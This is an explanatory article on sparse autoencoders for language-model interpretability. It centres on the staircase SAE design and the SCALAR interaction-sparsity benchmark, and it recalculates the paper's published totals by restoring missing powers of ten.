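# Staircase sparse autoencoders and hierarchical features in dictionary learning

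## What sparse autoencoders do, and three meanings of feature hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long string of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers hope each item will match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a mention of a dog. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain a network by breaking it into components people can understand.

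The features a language model represents are presumably related to one another. For example, dogs are a kind of animal, and the later stages of a model's computation build on the earlier ones. Several SAE designs therefore impose some structure on the list of features. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) proposed the staircase SAE, which gives each layer of the model all the earlier layers' features plus a block of new ones. Researchers use "hierarchy" for at least three different structures of this sort, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

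### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector has the same length at every layer, which is 64 numbers in the toy transformer that Fillingham and colleagues studied and thousands in large models.

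Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The addition matters for SAEs because the vector at layer 8 may still contain what layer 2 added. If layer 2 adds a pattern of numbers (equivalently, a direction in the space of possible vectors), that pattern stays in the sum until a later layer adds a component that cancels it.

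SAEs also work on other activation vectors, such as the outputs of the individual neurons inside a layer.

### More features than dimensions

A single neuron in a language model usually represents more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. On this view, each feature (a property that the model represents) has its own direction, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

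A space of 64 dimensions has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. More directions fit if they overlap a little. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions in this way, the arrangement is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up some of the others. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand fully.

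*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ gives feature 1, and the positive part of $-h$ gives feature 2. This works unless both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, this method recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear method recovers at most half, however rare the features are, so discarding negative values is essential.

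With three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, the same method exactly recovers any feature that is present alone, whatever its strength. If all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, so the input is identical to one with no features.

Superposition clearly occurs in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for trained language models. Neurons that respond to more than one feature are not enough to confirm it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

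### How an SAE finds candidate features

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, so an SAE has to estimate them from activations alone. The procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is to collect activation vectors from the model, train the SAE on them, and then interpret what it has learned.

The version that matters most here is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models. For an activation vector $x$ of length $d$ and an SAE with $n$ units, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

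$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, then multiplies by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which has one row per unit, to measure how strongly the result points along each row. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which gives $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per unit, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the columns for the units TopK kept, each multiplied by its value in $z$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error.

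Each of the $n$ units is a latent, with an encoder direction that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. L0 is the number of latents active on an input. Earlier SAEs kept L0 low by adding a penalty on the total size of the latent activations to the loss, which also shrank those activations towards zero. In a TopK SAE, the researcher instead chooses $K$, the maximum L0.

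For example, a sparse autoencoder could have $d = 2$, four latents, $K = 1$, no offset, and encoder directions equal to its decoder directions. The input is $x = (3.1,\ 3.9)$.

| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.90 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.10 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $4.98 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.988,\ 3.984)$. Its squared error is 0.0196, against a squared length of 24.82 for $x$, so the fit is very good. The vector $x$ is also exactly 3.1 times direction 1 plus 3.9 times direction 2, but that description needs two active latents, and $K = 1$ allows only one. If the model was representing two separate properties, the SAE has found their combination instead of each one separately, and the loss would not reveal the difference.

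With these weights, raising $K$ to 2 does not help. The two best-matching latents, 3 and 2, overlap, so their sum overshoots to (2.988, 7.884). To fix this, training would have to move the encoder directions away from the decoder directions, which is possible because the two matrices are separate.

This is why it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". A latent is part of the SAE, and whether it matches a feature of the model is an empirical question. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that used synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. A TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure isn't universal, but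 no one could have told the cases apart without already knowing the true directions.

The researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, so the size does not show how many features the model has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

### The same feature, learned again at every layer

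Gao and colleagues trained on one layer near the end of the network. Researchers who want to cover the whole model usually train a separate SAE for each layer, with no connection between them. A direction stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, so each of these SAEs receives the same persistent feature and may learn it again. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Ameisen and colleagues (2025) where this duplication produced a seven-step chain of latents in a traced computation. Latents that spanned several layers replaced the chain at its first layer.

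The copies can also differ. Fillingham and colleagues observe that a feature with its own latent at one layer may have none at the next, or several narrower ones. A diagram of which latents influence which will then include connections that come from the SAEs rather than from the model.

### Three meanings of hierarchy

In a hierarchy **across layers**, features at later layers depend on features at earlier ones. A model might compute a late-layer "European capital" feature from early-layer features for the tokens "Paris" and "Rome". A later layer may also carry a feature forward unchanged. For example, a feature for French text that appears at layer 2 and is still there at layer 10 is a pass-through feature.

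**Across levels of generality.** One feature is a special case of another. "Dog" implies "animal", so every input with the dog feature also has the animal feature. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. SAEs have a characteristic failure on such pairs, called feature absorption, in which the parent's latent doesn't fire on inputs where a child's latent already supplies the parent's direction.

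**Across dictionary sizes.** The model and the activations stay fixed, and only the SAE gets wider. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. There were three at 4,096 latents and many more at 16,384. They used the term feature splitting for this replacement of one general latent by several specific ones as the dictionary grows.

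The three base64 latents had intelligible roles. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for. The latents' effects on the model's predictions also became more specific in wider dictionaries. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made generic continuations such as "denominator" more likely. In the widest of the three dictionaries, a narrower latent for "the" in machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

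From examples like these, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has an ideal set of very fine features, packed in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary returns a coarse summary of each cluster. They also found that latents do not form a strict tree across dictionary sizes, because they can merge as well as split from one size to the next.

Splitting may not always uncover finer features. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose result Shi and colleagues review, generated data from two clusters of random points in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents beat the best possible two-latent dictionary on the standard objective of reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty. An SAE's objective can therefore reward splitting even when the data have no finer structure, although the calculation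 does not apply directly to TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the same researchers found one two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. These latents fired on small groups of prompts with no apparent theme.

Another possibility is that many specific latents are combinations, like latent 3 in the worked example. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, with about four of its latents active per direction. This suggests that many latents are combinations, but as Shi and colleagues note, the test used only the SAE's weights, not the model's activations. I therefore take no position on what causes splitting.

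### Why none of the three implies another

The base64 latent in Bricken and colleagues' model split even though the model has only one layer, so a hierarchy across dictionary sizes can exist without a hierarchy across layers. A hierarchy across layers also doesn't require different dictionary sizes, since the French-text feature links layer 2 to layer 10 even if the SAEs at both layers have the same width.

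That feature is also no more general at layer 2 than at layer 10, so depth and generality are different things. When one feature is computed from others, the more specific feature can even come first, as when "Paris" comes before the more general "European capital". Parent and child features can also be at the same depth. "Animal" and "dog" can both be directions in one activation vector, and a single dictionary can have a latent for each.

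Dictionary size and generality are the easiest pair to confuse, because split latents look like children, each firing on part of what the old latent covered. But the two-cluster data had no child features for the extra latents to match. A wider dictionary can also contain latents that don't refine anything in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues added latents from a large dictionary to a small one, choosing those that resembled nothing already there. The small dictionary's reconstruction error fell by about 10% because these latents carried information it had missed.

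In a staircase SAE, the dictionary gets wider as the layers get deeper, so depth and dictionary size change together. A latent may first appear at layer 5 because the model computes something new there, or because the wider dictionary has room for it. Neither explanation implies that the latent is more specific than earlier ones.

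## How a staircase SAE works

A staircase SAE is a set of SAEs that share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, with one SAE for each place where researchers read the residual stream. The earliest SAE uses a small part of both matrices. Each later SAE uses everything the previous one uses plus a new block of latents, which Fillingham and colleagues call a chunk. The name describes these widening dictionaries and is unrelated to the "staircase property" of learning theory, which Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues defined for functions of binary inputs in *The staircase property* (2021).

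Fillingham and colleagues developed the design on a four-layer transformer with about 216,000 parameters, which they trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They read the residual stream at five positions. Position 1 is the input to the first layer, position 5 is the output of the last, and the other three are between layers.

### Shared matrices and growing slices

Let $d$ be the length of the activation vector, $n$ the number of latents in a chunk and $L$ the number of layers. There are then $L+1$ positions and $N = n(L+1)$ latents in total. The shared encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $N$ rows and $d$ columns, and the shared decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $N$ columns. The SAE at position $i$ uses the first $ni$ latents, which means the first $ni$ rows of the encoder and the first $ni$ columns of the decoder:

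$$W_{\text{enc}}^{i} = W_{\text{enc}}[1{:}ni,\ :\,] \in \mathbb{R}^{ni \times d}$$

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{i} = W_{\text{dec}}[\,:,\ 1{:}ni] \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times ni}$$

These shapes are standard, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses them. *SCALAR* selects the same rows and columns but reverses the stated shapes, giving a $d \times N$ encoder. In the toy model, that encoder would have only 64 rows, but the first slice needs 512. *SCALAR*'s own formula for a TopK SAE requires the shapes given here, so the error is only in the notation.

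With $h^i$ for the activation vector at position $i$, the SAE there computes

$$z^i = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{i}(h^i - b_{\text{dec}}^{i}) + b_{\text{enc}}^{i})\big)$$

$$\hat{h}^i = W_{\text{dec}}^{i}\, z^i + b_{\text{dec}}^{i}$$

This differs from the TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues in two ways. Each latent has an encoder bias, a learned number that the SAE adds to the latent's match before selection. The SAE also applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so fewer than $K$ latents may be active on an input.

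The only activation vector in these formulas is $h^i$. If a latent from chunk 1 is active at position 4, the SAE has computed its value from the vector at position 4, and nothing passes from one SAE to another. Fillingham and colleagues wanted this property. They argue that some other designs obscure what each layer represents by learning one set of latents for several layers at once.

During training, the reconstruction error at each position updates every weight in that position's slice. Errors at all five positions therefore shape chunk 1, while only the error at position 5 shapes chunk 5. (Matryoshka SAEs also nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, but at a single layer.)

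A small example with $d = 2$, chunks of one latent, $K = 2$, zero biases and two positions shows why sharing latents helps. The latent in chunk 1 has direction $(1, 0)$ and the one in chunk 2 has direction $(0, 1)$. On some token the vector at position 1 is $(2, 0)$, so the first latent fires with value 2. The layer then adds $(0, 3)$, and the vector at position 2 is $(2, 3)$. There the first latent fires with value 2 again, the second fires with value 3, and the reconstruction is exact. An independent SAE with a single latent at position 2 would have only one direction for both components, so it could not reconstruct them exactly if they varied separately from token to token.

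The new latent in this example covers only what the layer added. Fillingham and colleagues hoped for this outcome because a pass-through feature would then keep one latent through successive layers and contribute one connection per layer to a circuit diagram. The architecture makes this reuse possible, but training minimises reconstruction error and does not directly reward it.

### Why each position has its own biases

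The biases are the only parameters that the SAEs do not share. Each position has a decoder bias of length $d$, which centres the activations there, and an encoder bias with one entry for each of its $ni$ latents. Before the ReLU, latent $j$ at position $i$ has the value

$$w_j \cdot h^i + \big(b_{\text{enc},j}^{i} - w_j \cdot b_{\text{dec}}^{i}\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's encoder direction. The bracket does not depend on the input. A shared latent therefore measures the same direction at every position, and the biases change only how strong the match must be before the latent can fire.

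A large negative entry in a position's encoder bias keeps the corresponding latent off at that position. This matters when a direction is useful early in the model but not later, for instance because a later layer has cancelled what was there and written something else in its place. If the positions shared an encoder bias, using it to switch the latent off at position 3 would also switch it off at position 1, where it may still be needed.

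The separate biases also support the claim by Fillingham and colleagues that a staircase SAE can reproduce whatever separate SAEs with $n$ latents each can do. Their paper gives the key step of the argument. Written out for TopK SAEs with $K \le n$, the argument starts from any $L+1$ independent SAEs, where the SAE at position $i$ has encoder $A_i$, decoder $D_i$, encoder bias $a_i$ and decoder bias $c_i$.

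1. Stack the independent encoders to form $W_{\text{enc}}$, so that $A_i$ fills the rows of chunk $i$. Place the decoders side by side in the same order to form $W_{\text{dec}}$.
2. At position $i$, set the decoder bias to $c_i$. Set the encoder bias to $a_i$ on chunk $i$ and to $-\infty$ on all $n(i-1)$ earlier latents.
3. The ReLU now turns every earlier latent into zero, and the latents of chunk $i$ have exactly the values they had in the independent SAE.
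4. No value is negative after the ReLU, so the zeros from earlier chunks cannot displace a positive value from the top $K$. If chunk $i$ has fewer than $K$ positive values, zeros fill the remaining places and add nothing.
5. The reconstruction is therefore $D_i$ times the independent SAE's latent values, plus $c_i$, which is what the independent SAE would have produced.

A finite bias of $-B$ can replace the infinite one if a latent's match on the data never exceeds $B$. Step 2 would fail with a shared encoder bias, because the latents of chunk 1 need a finite bias at position 1 and $-\infty$ at position 2.

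So for a given $n$ and $K$, the lowest possible reconstruction error of a staircase SAE is no higher than that of independent SAEs. Training may not reach this minimum, and apparently did not for the detached variant described later. The comparison is only with narrow SAEs. A separate SAE at position 5 with $5n$ latents could reproduce the staircase's last slice exactly, so it is at least as expressive as that slice.

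### What the design costs

In the toy model $d = 64$ and $n = 512$. The five dictionaries have 512, 1,024, 1,536, 2,048 and 2,560 latents. The last of these contains all the others, so the shared encoder and decoder together hold $2 \times 64 \times 2{,}560 = 327{,}680$ weights. Five independent SAEs of width 512 hold $5 \times 2 \times 64 \times 512$, which is the same number. (Either way, the SAEs have more parameters than the model they are meant to explain.)

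The staircase does need more encoder biases, $512 \times (1+2+3+4+5) = 7{,}680$ against 2,560 for the independent SAEs. Both designs have 320 decoder biases. The extra 5,120 parameters raise the total by about 1.5%, from 330,560 to 335,680, which matches the figure Fillingham and colleagues give. In general, the extra biases are $L/(4d)$ of the weight count, a fraction that is smaller for realistic models. It would be about 0.4% for a staircase over all 13 positions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and $d = 768$.

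The staircase encoders need more computation than independent encoders with the same number of parameters. For each token in the toy model, the five staircase encoders compute 7,680 matches in total, three times the 2,560 that the independent encoders compute. This ratio grows with the number of layers.

### Reconstruction at equal parameter count

Unlike independent SAEs, a staircase SAE shares weights across positions and gives later positions more latents to choose from. Fillingham and colleagues trained several baselines that separate these two changes, all with $K = 10$.

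| Design | Latents at positions 1 to 5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow independent SAEs | 512 at each | 327,680 |
| Staircase | 512 rising to 2,560 | 327,680 |
| Wide tied SAEs (same matrices everywhere) | 2,560 at each | 327,680 |
| Untied staircase (separate matrices at each position) | 512 rising to 2,560 | 983,040 |
| Wide independent SAEs | 2,560 at each | 1,638,400 |

They measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose when SAE reconstructions replaced the true activations. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts the next character, so a smaller rise means the reconstruction kept more of what the model uses. Among the designs with 327,680 weights, the staircase had the smallest rise. The two designs with more weights tended to reconstruct better, as expected.

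The staircase's advantage over narrow independent SAEs is not very surprising. At position 5 it selects its ten latents from 2,560 candidates, while the narrow SAE selects from 512, and more candidates for the same $K$ usually give a better fit. Some of the benefit presumably comes from width alone, which the staircase gains without extra weights.

The staircase's win over the wide tied SAEs is harder to explain. A tied SAE with separate biases at each position could reproduce the staircase exactly, by switching off latents 513 to 2,560 at position 1, latents 1,025 to 2,560 at position 2, and so on. *SCALAR* does not specify whether the tied baseline had separate biases, but its parameter counts suggest that it did. If so, the tied SAE can represent anything the staircase can, and the staircase's better score is not evidence of greater capacity. There are two other possible explanations,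 though both are guesses. The staircase may be easier to train, because its last chunk is reserved for position 5, whereas every latent in the tied SAE is trained on all five positions. Or the tied SAE may have had the lower squared error, which is what training minimises, but still distorted the model's predictions more.

### How much later positions reuse earlier chunks

Since a staircase SAE can imitate independent SAEs, training might have ended there, with each position using its own chunk and nothing else. To check, Fillingham and colleagues counted how many active latents came from each chunk at each position. In the ordinary staircase, around 55 to 75% of the active latents came from earlier chunks and the remaining 25 to 45% were new. With ten active latents, that is roughly six or seven old ones and three or four new ones. (Position 1 has no earlier chunk, so the range can only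 describe positions 2 to 5.)

This rules out the imitation of independent SAEs, for which the figure would be zero. It is less impressive against another natural baseline. If a position used all its available chunks equally, the share from earlier chunks would be $(i-1)/i$:

| Position | Share from earlier chunks under equal use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% |

The measured range of 55 to 75% falls within this range. Selecting latents at each position without regard to their chunk would give similar percentages, so the high percentage mostly reflects how many old latents are available.

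Fillingham and colleagues add that each position tends to favour its own chunk. The figures support this at position 5, where at least a quarter of the active latents were new, compared with a fifth under equal use. They don't support it at position 2, where only two chunks are available. If at least 55% of the active latents there were old, chunk 1 supplied more than chunk 2. These departures from equal use are small, and the percentages are approximate.

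A bigger problem with reading the result as persistence is that the count does not track individual latents. Suppose latents 17 and 40 are active on some character at position 1, and latents 203 and 388 are active on the same character at position 2. All four belong to chunk 1, so the count for position 2 shows two old latents, just as it would if 17 and 40 had fired again. Only if they had fired again would the SAEs have found something that persisted, because the same latents would be active on the same token in two layers.

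Even "reuse" may be too strong a word. Each position has its own biases, so a latent in chunk 1 can be off at position 1 and on at position 5. The error at position 5 also trains chunk 1, so training could make such a latent specific to the end of the model. The count would still class it as a latent from the earliest chunk, but being in chunk 1 means only that position 1 had access to it.

A more direct measurement would take the latents active on each token at one position and find what fraction are also active on that token at the next position. The same fraction for mismatched tokens would serve as a control, since some latents fire on almost every token. The percentages are compatible with earlier work on pass-through features in ordinary SAEs, as Fillingham and colleagues say, but they would also be compatible with much less persistence.

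### When later positions cannot change earlier chunks

Fillingham and colleagues also trained a detached variant, in which each position could update only its own chunk. The SAE at position 2 could still use latents from chunk 1, but its errors no longer changed chunk 1's weights. Chunk 1 therefore learned to reconstruct only position 1.

Each position relied almost entirely on its own chunk and rarely reused older latents. The variant also reconstructed worse than both the ordinary staircase and independent SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues conclude that every position should train all the weights it uses.

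It is less clear what the result implies about the model's features, and the paper does not test the interpretations that follow. Joint training may be what makes the early latents useful at later positions. If so, chunk 1 of an ordinary staircase contains compromises that work tolerably well at several positions, and latents that suit only position 1 are of little use at position 2. That would cast doubt on the idea behind the design, because if the model carried many features forward unchanged, latents that had learned those features at position 1 should work at position 2 without further training.

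Or the failure may be one of optimisation, with good features going unused, for example because of mismatched scale. TopK selects latents by the size of their values, which is partly arbitrary if decoder columns can have any length. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by ten and dividing its decoder column by ten makes its value ten times larger without changing what it adds to the reconstruction. In the detached variant, training can adjust the scale of chunk 2 so that its latents are selected at position 2, but chunk 1 keeps whatever scale suits position 1. If activations at position 2 are larger or differently distributed, the old latents could drop out of the top $K$ even when they point in useful directions.

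Separate encoder biases might have helped the old latents become active again, but perhaps these biases were frozen too. Fillingham and colleagues describe each position as optimising only the parameters "related to its own feature chunk". If this restriction applies to the encoder biases, position 2 could not change the thresholds of the latents it inherited.

Timing may also matter. All the chunks train together, so early in training chunk 1's latents are still changing as position 2 uses them, while chunk 2 responds directly to the error at that position. Once chunk 2's latents fill the top $K$, little in the training pushes chunk 1's latents back into it. Shi and colleagues describe an additional loss that trains latents that never fire on whatever the reconstruction has missed. The loss that Fillingham and colleagues give for their TopK SAEs includes only reconstruction error.

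The detached staircase did worse than independent SAEs, which suggests that an optimisation problem was at least partly responsible. It would have done as well as they did if it had ignored its earlier chunks. A shortage of useful early features cannot explain the gap, since independent SAEs have no early features to draw on. But the variant may have both trained badly and had few early features worth reusing.

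One way to separate them would be to train chunk 1 on position 1 until it stops improving, freeze it, and then reconstruct position 2 from chunk 1 alone, with a learned scale and threshold for each latent. Good reconstruction would mean that the features persist and the detached variant failed to use them. If reconstruction were poor even on the part of the vector already present at position 1, the reuse in ordinary staircases would more likely come from joint training.

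## What the tests of staircase SAEs show

Fillingham and colleagues designed staircase SAEs to simplify circuit diagrams. They counted the active latents from earlier chunks, but that count can't show whether the diagrams are simpler, because it ignores connections between latents. They therefore built a benchmark called SCALAR (Sparse Connectivity Assessment of Latent Activation Relationships), which measures interaction sparsity, meaning how few connections between the latents of two SAEs are enough to preserve the model's output.

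According to the LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, standard SAE training leaves each latent slightly sensitive to many earlier latents. The post compares this to a Python function with ten thousand inputs, which is much harder to understand than one with ten.

The main result is that staircase SAEs improve interaction sparsity by about 60% over ordinary TopK SAEs. However, the published totals contain an arithmetic error, and nearly all of the improvement comes from how the score adjusts for dictionary size.

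### From ranked connections to a score

SCALAR needs an upstream SAE and a downstream SAE. Each upstream latent can connect to each downstream latent, so two SAEs with 512 latents each have 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections.

The first step is to rank the connections by importance. Each downstream latent is a function $f$ of the upstream latents: decode the upstream latents into an activation vector, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, and encode the result. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, divide the output of $f$ among its inputs. If the upstream latents have values $v = (v_1, v_2, \dots)$, the share of latent $i$ is

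$$a_i = v_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(zv)\, dz$$

The integral is the average slope of $f$ with respect to latent $i$ as all the upstream latents rise together from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to $f(v) - f(0)$.

For example, suppose $f = \max(0,\ v_1 + v_2 - 1)$ and the upstream latents have values 2 and 1, so that $f = 2$. Along the path from zero, $f$ is flat for the first third and then has slope 1 in each latent. The shares are therefore $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, which sum to 2. Using only the slope at the end of the path would give shares of 2 and 1, which sum to 3 instead of 2.

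Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points. They compute the shares on 576 samples from the training data and rank each connection by the root mean square of its shares. Two rankings from different samples were virtually identical.

The second step keeps only the top $n$ connections. To compute each downstream latent in the reduced circuit, the method zeroes every upstream latent that has no kept connection to it, runs the model between the two SAEs, and records only that downstream latent's value. A downstream latent with no kept connections stays at zero. The downstream SAE then decodes all these latents together, and the rest of the model computes a prediction from the result.

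The third step compares this prediction with the original model's. If the original model gives the next character the probabilities $p$ and the reduced circuit gives $q$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

This is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to characters that are likely under the original model. The benchmark averages it over all positions in 50 prompts.

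Repeating the last two steps for 35 values of $n$ between 1 and 262,144 gives a curve of error against number of connections. The absolute SCALAR score is the area under this curve, and the relative score is that area divided by the number of possible connections. Lower is better for both scores.

### What the area measures

The horizontal axis must be linear, since many of the reported areas are in the hundreds of thousands and a logarithmic axis would give areas in the tens at most. Half of a linear axis from 1 to 262,144 covers circuits with more than 131,072 connections. Circuits with up to 1,024 connections, the only ones a person could hope to read, take up 0.4% of the axis, so a design could be much better at 500 connections and barely change its score.

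The area also depends on reconstruction quality. Because the comparison is with the original model, some error remains even when the circuit keeps every connection. A pair of SAEs can therefore improve its score by reconstructing better, even if its connections are no sparser.

The ranking may also be a problem. TopK selects latents by comparing them with each other, so a small upstream change can push one downstream latent out and bring in another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this on five public pairs of TopK SAEs from adjacent layers. Setting one upstream latent to zero changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in latent values.

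A prediction based only on slopes misses these jumps. On one Pythia-70M pair, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Repeating the TopK selection on the predicted values reduced this to 12%. Li also improved integrated gradients by adding the same step.

The second step of SCALAR reruns the selection, so it correctly measures the error for a given set of connections. But a better ranking might reach the same error with fewer connections, and it could help some SAE designs more than others. Li did not test SCALAR, and found that the more accurate latent values gave worse predictions of the model's output on a grammar task. So I wouldn't discard the rankings on this evidence.

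### Jacobian SAEs

The staircase design encourages sparse connections only indirectly. Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, train for them directly. They apply to a feedforward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. (The other main part, attention, moves information between tokens.)

The method trains two TopK SAEs together, one on the network's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Let $J_{ij}$ be the slope of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$. The matrix of these slopes is the Jacobian, and the loss is

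$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{K^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction errors. The third penalizes large slopes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the two SAEs are ordinary TopK SAEs.

With about 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the Jacobians have around a trillion entries, too many to compute in full for this penalty. But only $K$ latents are active on each side for any token, so at most $K^2$ entries per token matter, which is 1,024 for $K = 32$. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that gives these entries with three matrix multiplications for the feedforward networks in GPT-2-style models. Training a Jacobian pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

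The method produced far fewer large slopes than ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was only modestly worse when $\lambda$ was not too large. The latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, according to automatic scoring. The slopes were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method finds structure the model has learned.

Farnik and colleagues tested whether the slope also holds for larger changes by subtracting 1 from an input latent, when the median active value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent.

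Extending the method to a whole transformer layer is difficult because attention lets each token's vector depend on other tokens' vectors. Fillingham and colleagues calculate that the full Jacobian of an attention layer in GPT-2 Small, at 1,024 tokens, would have about $6 \times 10^{11}$ entries and take 2.25 terabytes to store. Even normalisation, a rescaling step before the feedforward network, makes the calculation too slow for training, so the team replaced it in their toy model with a function that acts on each number separately.

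### Published results on the toy model

The main experiments place pairs of SAEs around three different parts of the Shakespeare model:

- The feedforward layer, which is the feedforward network alone.
- The feedforward block, which adds the normalisation step and the addition back into the residual stream.
- The transformer block, which is a whole layer, including attention.

Fillingham and colleagues report these improvements over TopK SAEs, summed over the model's four layers. Negative numbers mean a worse score.

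| Design | Part of the model | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Feedforward layer | 8.54% | 8.54% |
| Staircase | Feedforward block | 19.24% | 59.67% |
| Staircase | Transformer block | −29.46% | 63.15% |

The two Jacobian figures are equal because Jacobian and TopK pairs have the same number of possible connections. The paper gives no result for staircase and Jacobian SAEs on the same part of the model, so 8.54% and 59.67% cannot be compared directly.

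The abstract gives the relative scores for staircase SAEs but omits the absolute scores, on which they did worse than TopK SAEs across transformer blocks.

### The totals with their powers of ten restored

The paper's appendix lists the score at each layer. It gives layers 0 and 1 in units of $10^4$ and layers 2 and 3 in units of $10^5$. The published totals follow exactly from adding the entries without these units. For the absolute score across feedforward blocks, the sums are

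$$\text{TopK: } 10.8 + 13.1 + 2.43 + 1.84 = 28.17$$

$$\text{Staircase: } 4.81 + 13.3 + 2.61 + 2.03 = 22.75$$

and $1 - 22.75/28.17 = 19.24\%$, the published figure. The same mistake reproduces the other four totals to two decimal places. Its effect is to give layers 0 and 1 ten times as much weight as layers 2 and 3.

Here are the absolute scores in thousands, with the units restored. The sums were recalculated from the paper's entries and do not appear in the paper.

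| Part and design | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer, TopK | 0.977 | 55.5 | 157 | 135 | 348.477 |
| Feedforward layer, Jacobian | 6.86 | 41.9 | 142 | 154 | 344.76 |
| Feedforward block, TopK | 108 | 131 | 243 | 184 | 666 |
| Feedforward block, staircase | 48.1 | 133 | 261 | 203 | 645.1 |
| Transformer block, TopK | 374 | 262 | 337 | 188 | 1,161 |
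| Transformer block, staircase | 348 | 431 | 699 | 424 | 1,902 |

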